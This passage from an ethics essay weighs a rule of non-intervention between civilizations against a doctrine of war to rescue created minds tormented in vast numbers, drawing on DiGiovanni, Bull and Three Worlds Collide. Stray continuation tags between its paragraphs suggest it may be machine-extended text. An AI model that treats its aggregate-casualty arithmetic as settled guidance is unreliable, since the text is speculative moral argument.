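A strict rule against using force over anything that happens inside another civilization would remove many of these causes of war. It would also forbid rescue, however great or certain the suffering. A secure prison might last for millions of years, far longer than a war. The makers of the tormented prisoners admit that their victims are in agony, so outsiders don't need to rely on a 1 per cent credence. If there were a quadrillion prisoners, a successful war that killed a trillion people would free a thousand prisoners for every person killed.

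DiGiovanni describes moral views on which preventing intense suffering has priority over every other good, and others on which it counts for much more. On any of these views, a peace that leaves a quadrillion minds in agony is a terrible outcome, though war is not automatically better, since it causes intense suffering too. Such a peace also exists only between civilizations, because the makers are already using force against the minds they hold prisoner. Bull thought that order among states was valuable because it served order among human beings generally. If created minds are moral patients, then by the same reasoning outsiders have little cause to value an order that protects only the makers.

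The symmetry argument may also count against the right of self-defence. A frightened state may sincerely invoke that right to attack a neighbour that meant no harm, yet hardly anyone concludes that states should give it up. A civilization that was certain its neighbour was tormenting a quadrillion minds might also attack despite a rule against wars of rescue, so the rule would mainly restrain the scrupulous. Its defenders can answer that even fanatics need allies, and would find fewer of them if nobody accepted rescue as a reason for war.

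Suppose a doctrine of rescue led to nineteen mistaken wars for every justified one, and each war killed a trillion people. If the justified war freed a quadrillion prisoners, simple addition would still favour the doctrine, because the twenty wars would kill twenty trillion. The case for war on a 1 per cent credence also relied on simple addition, so people who distrusted that method there may distrust it here. But the prisoners in this example are real, and anyone who would leave them in torment needs a better reason than the unreliability of guesses about consciousness.

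Strict non-intervention could also make people stop caring. In *Three Worlds Collide*, an old man who remembers a crueller age predicts that humans would be horrified by the deaths of the alien children, wait for somebody else to act, and soon come to think of the deaths as the way things had always been. A rule against using force to stop such things would make this easier.

Outsiders who accepted a rule of non-intervention could still criticize a civilization that imprisoned the minds it created, offer to pay for their release, and offer them refuge. If the civilization ignored all three, the prisoners would have to wait until it relented or died out.
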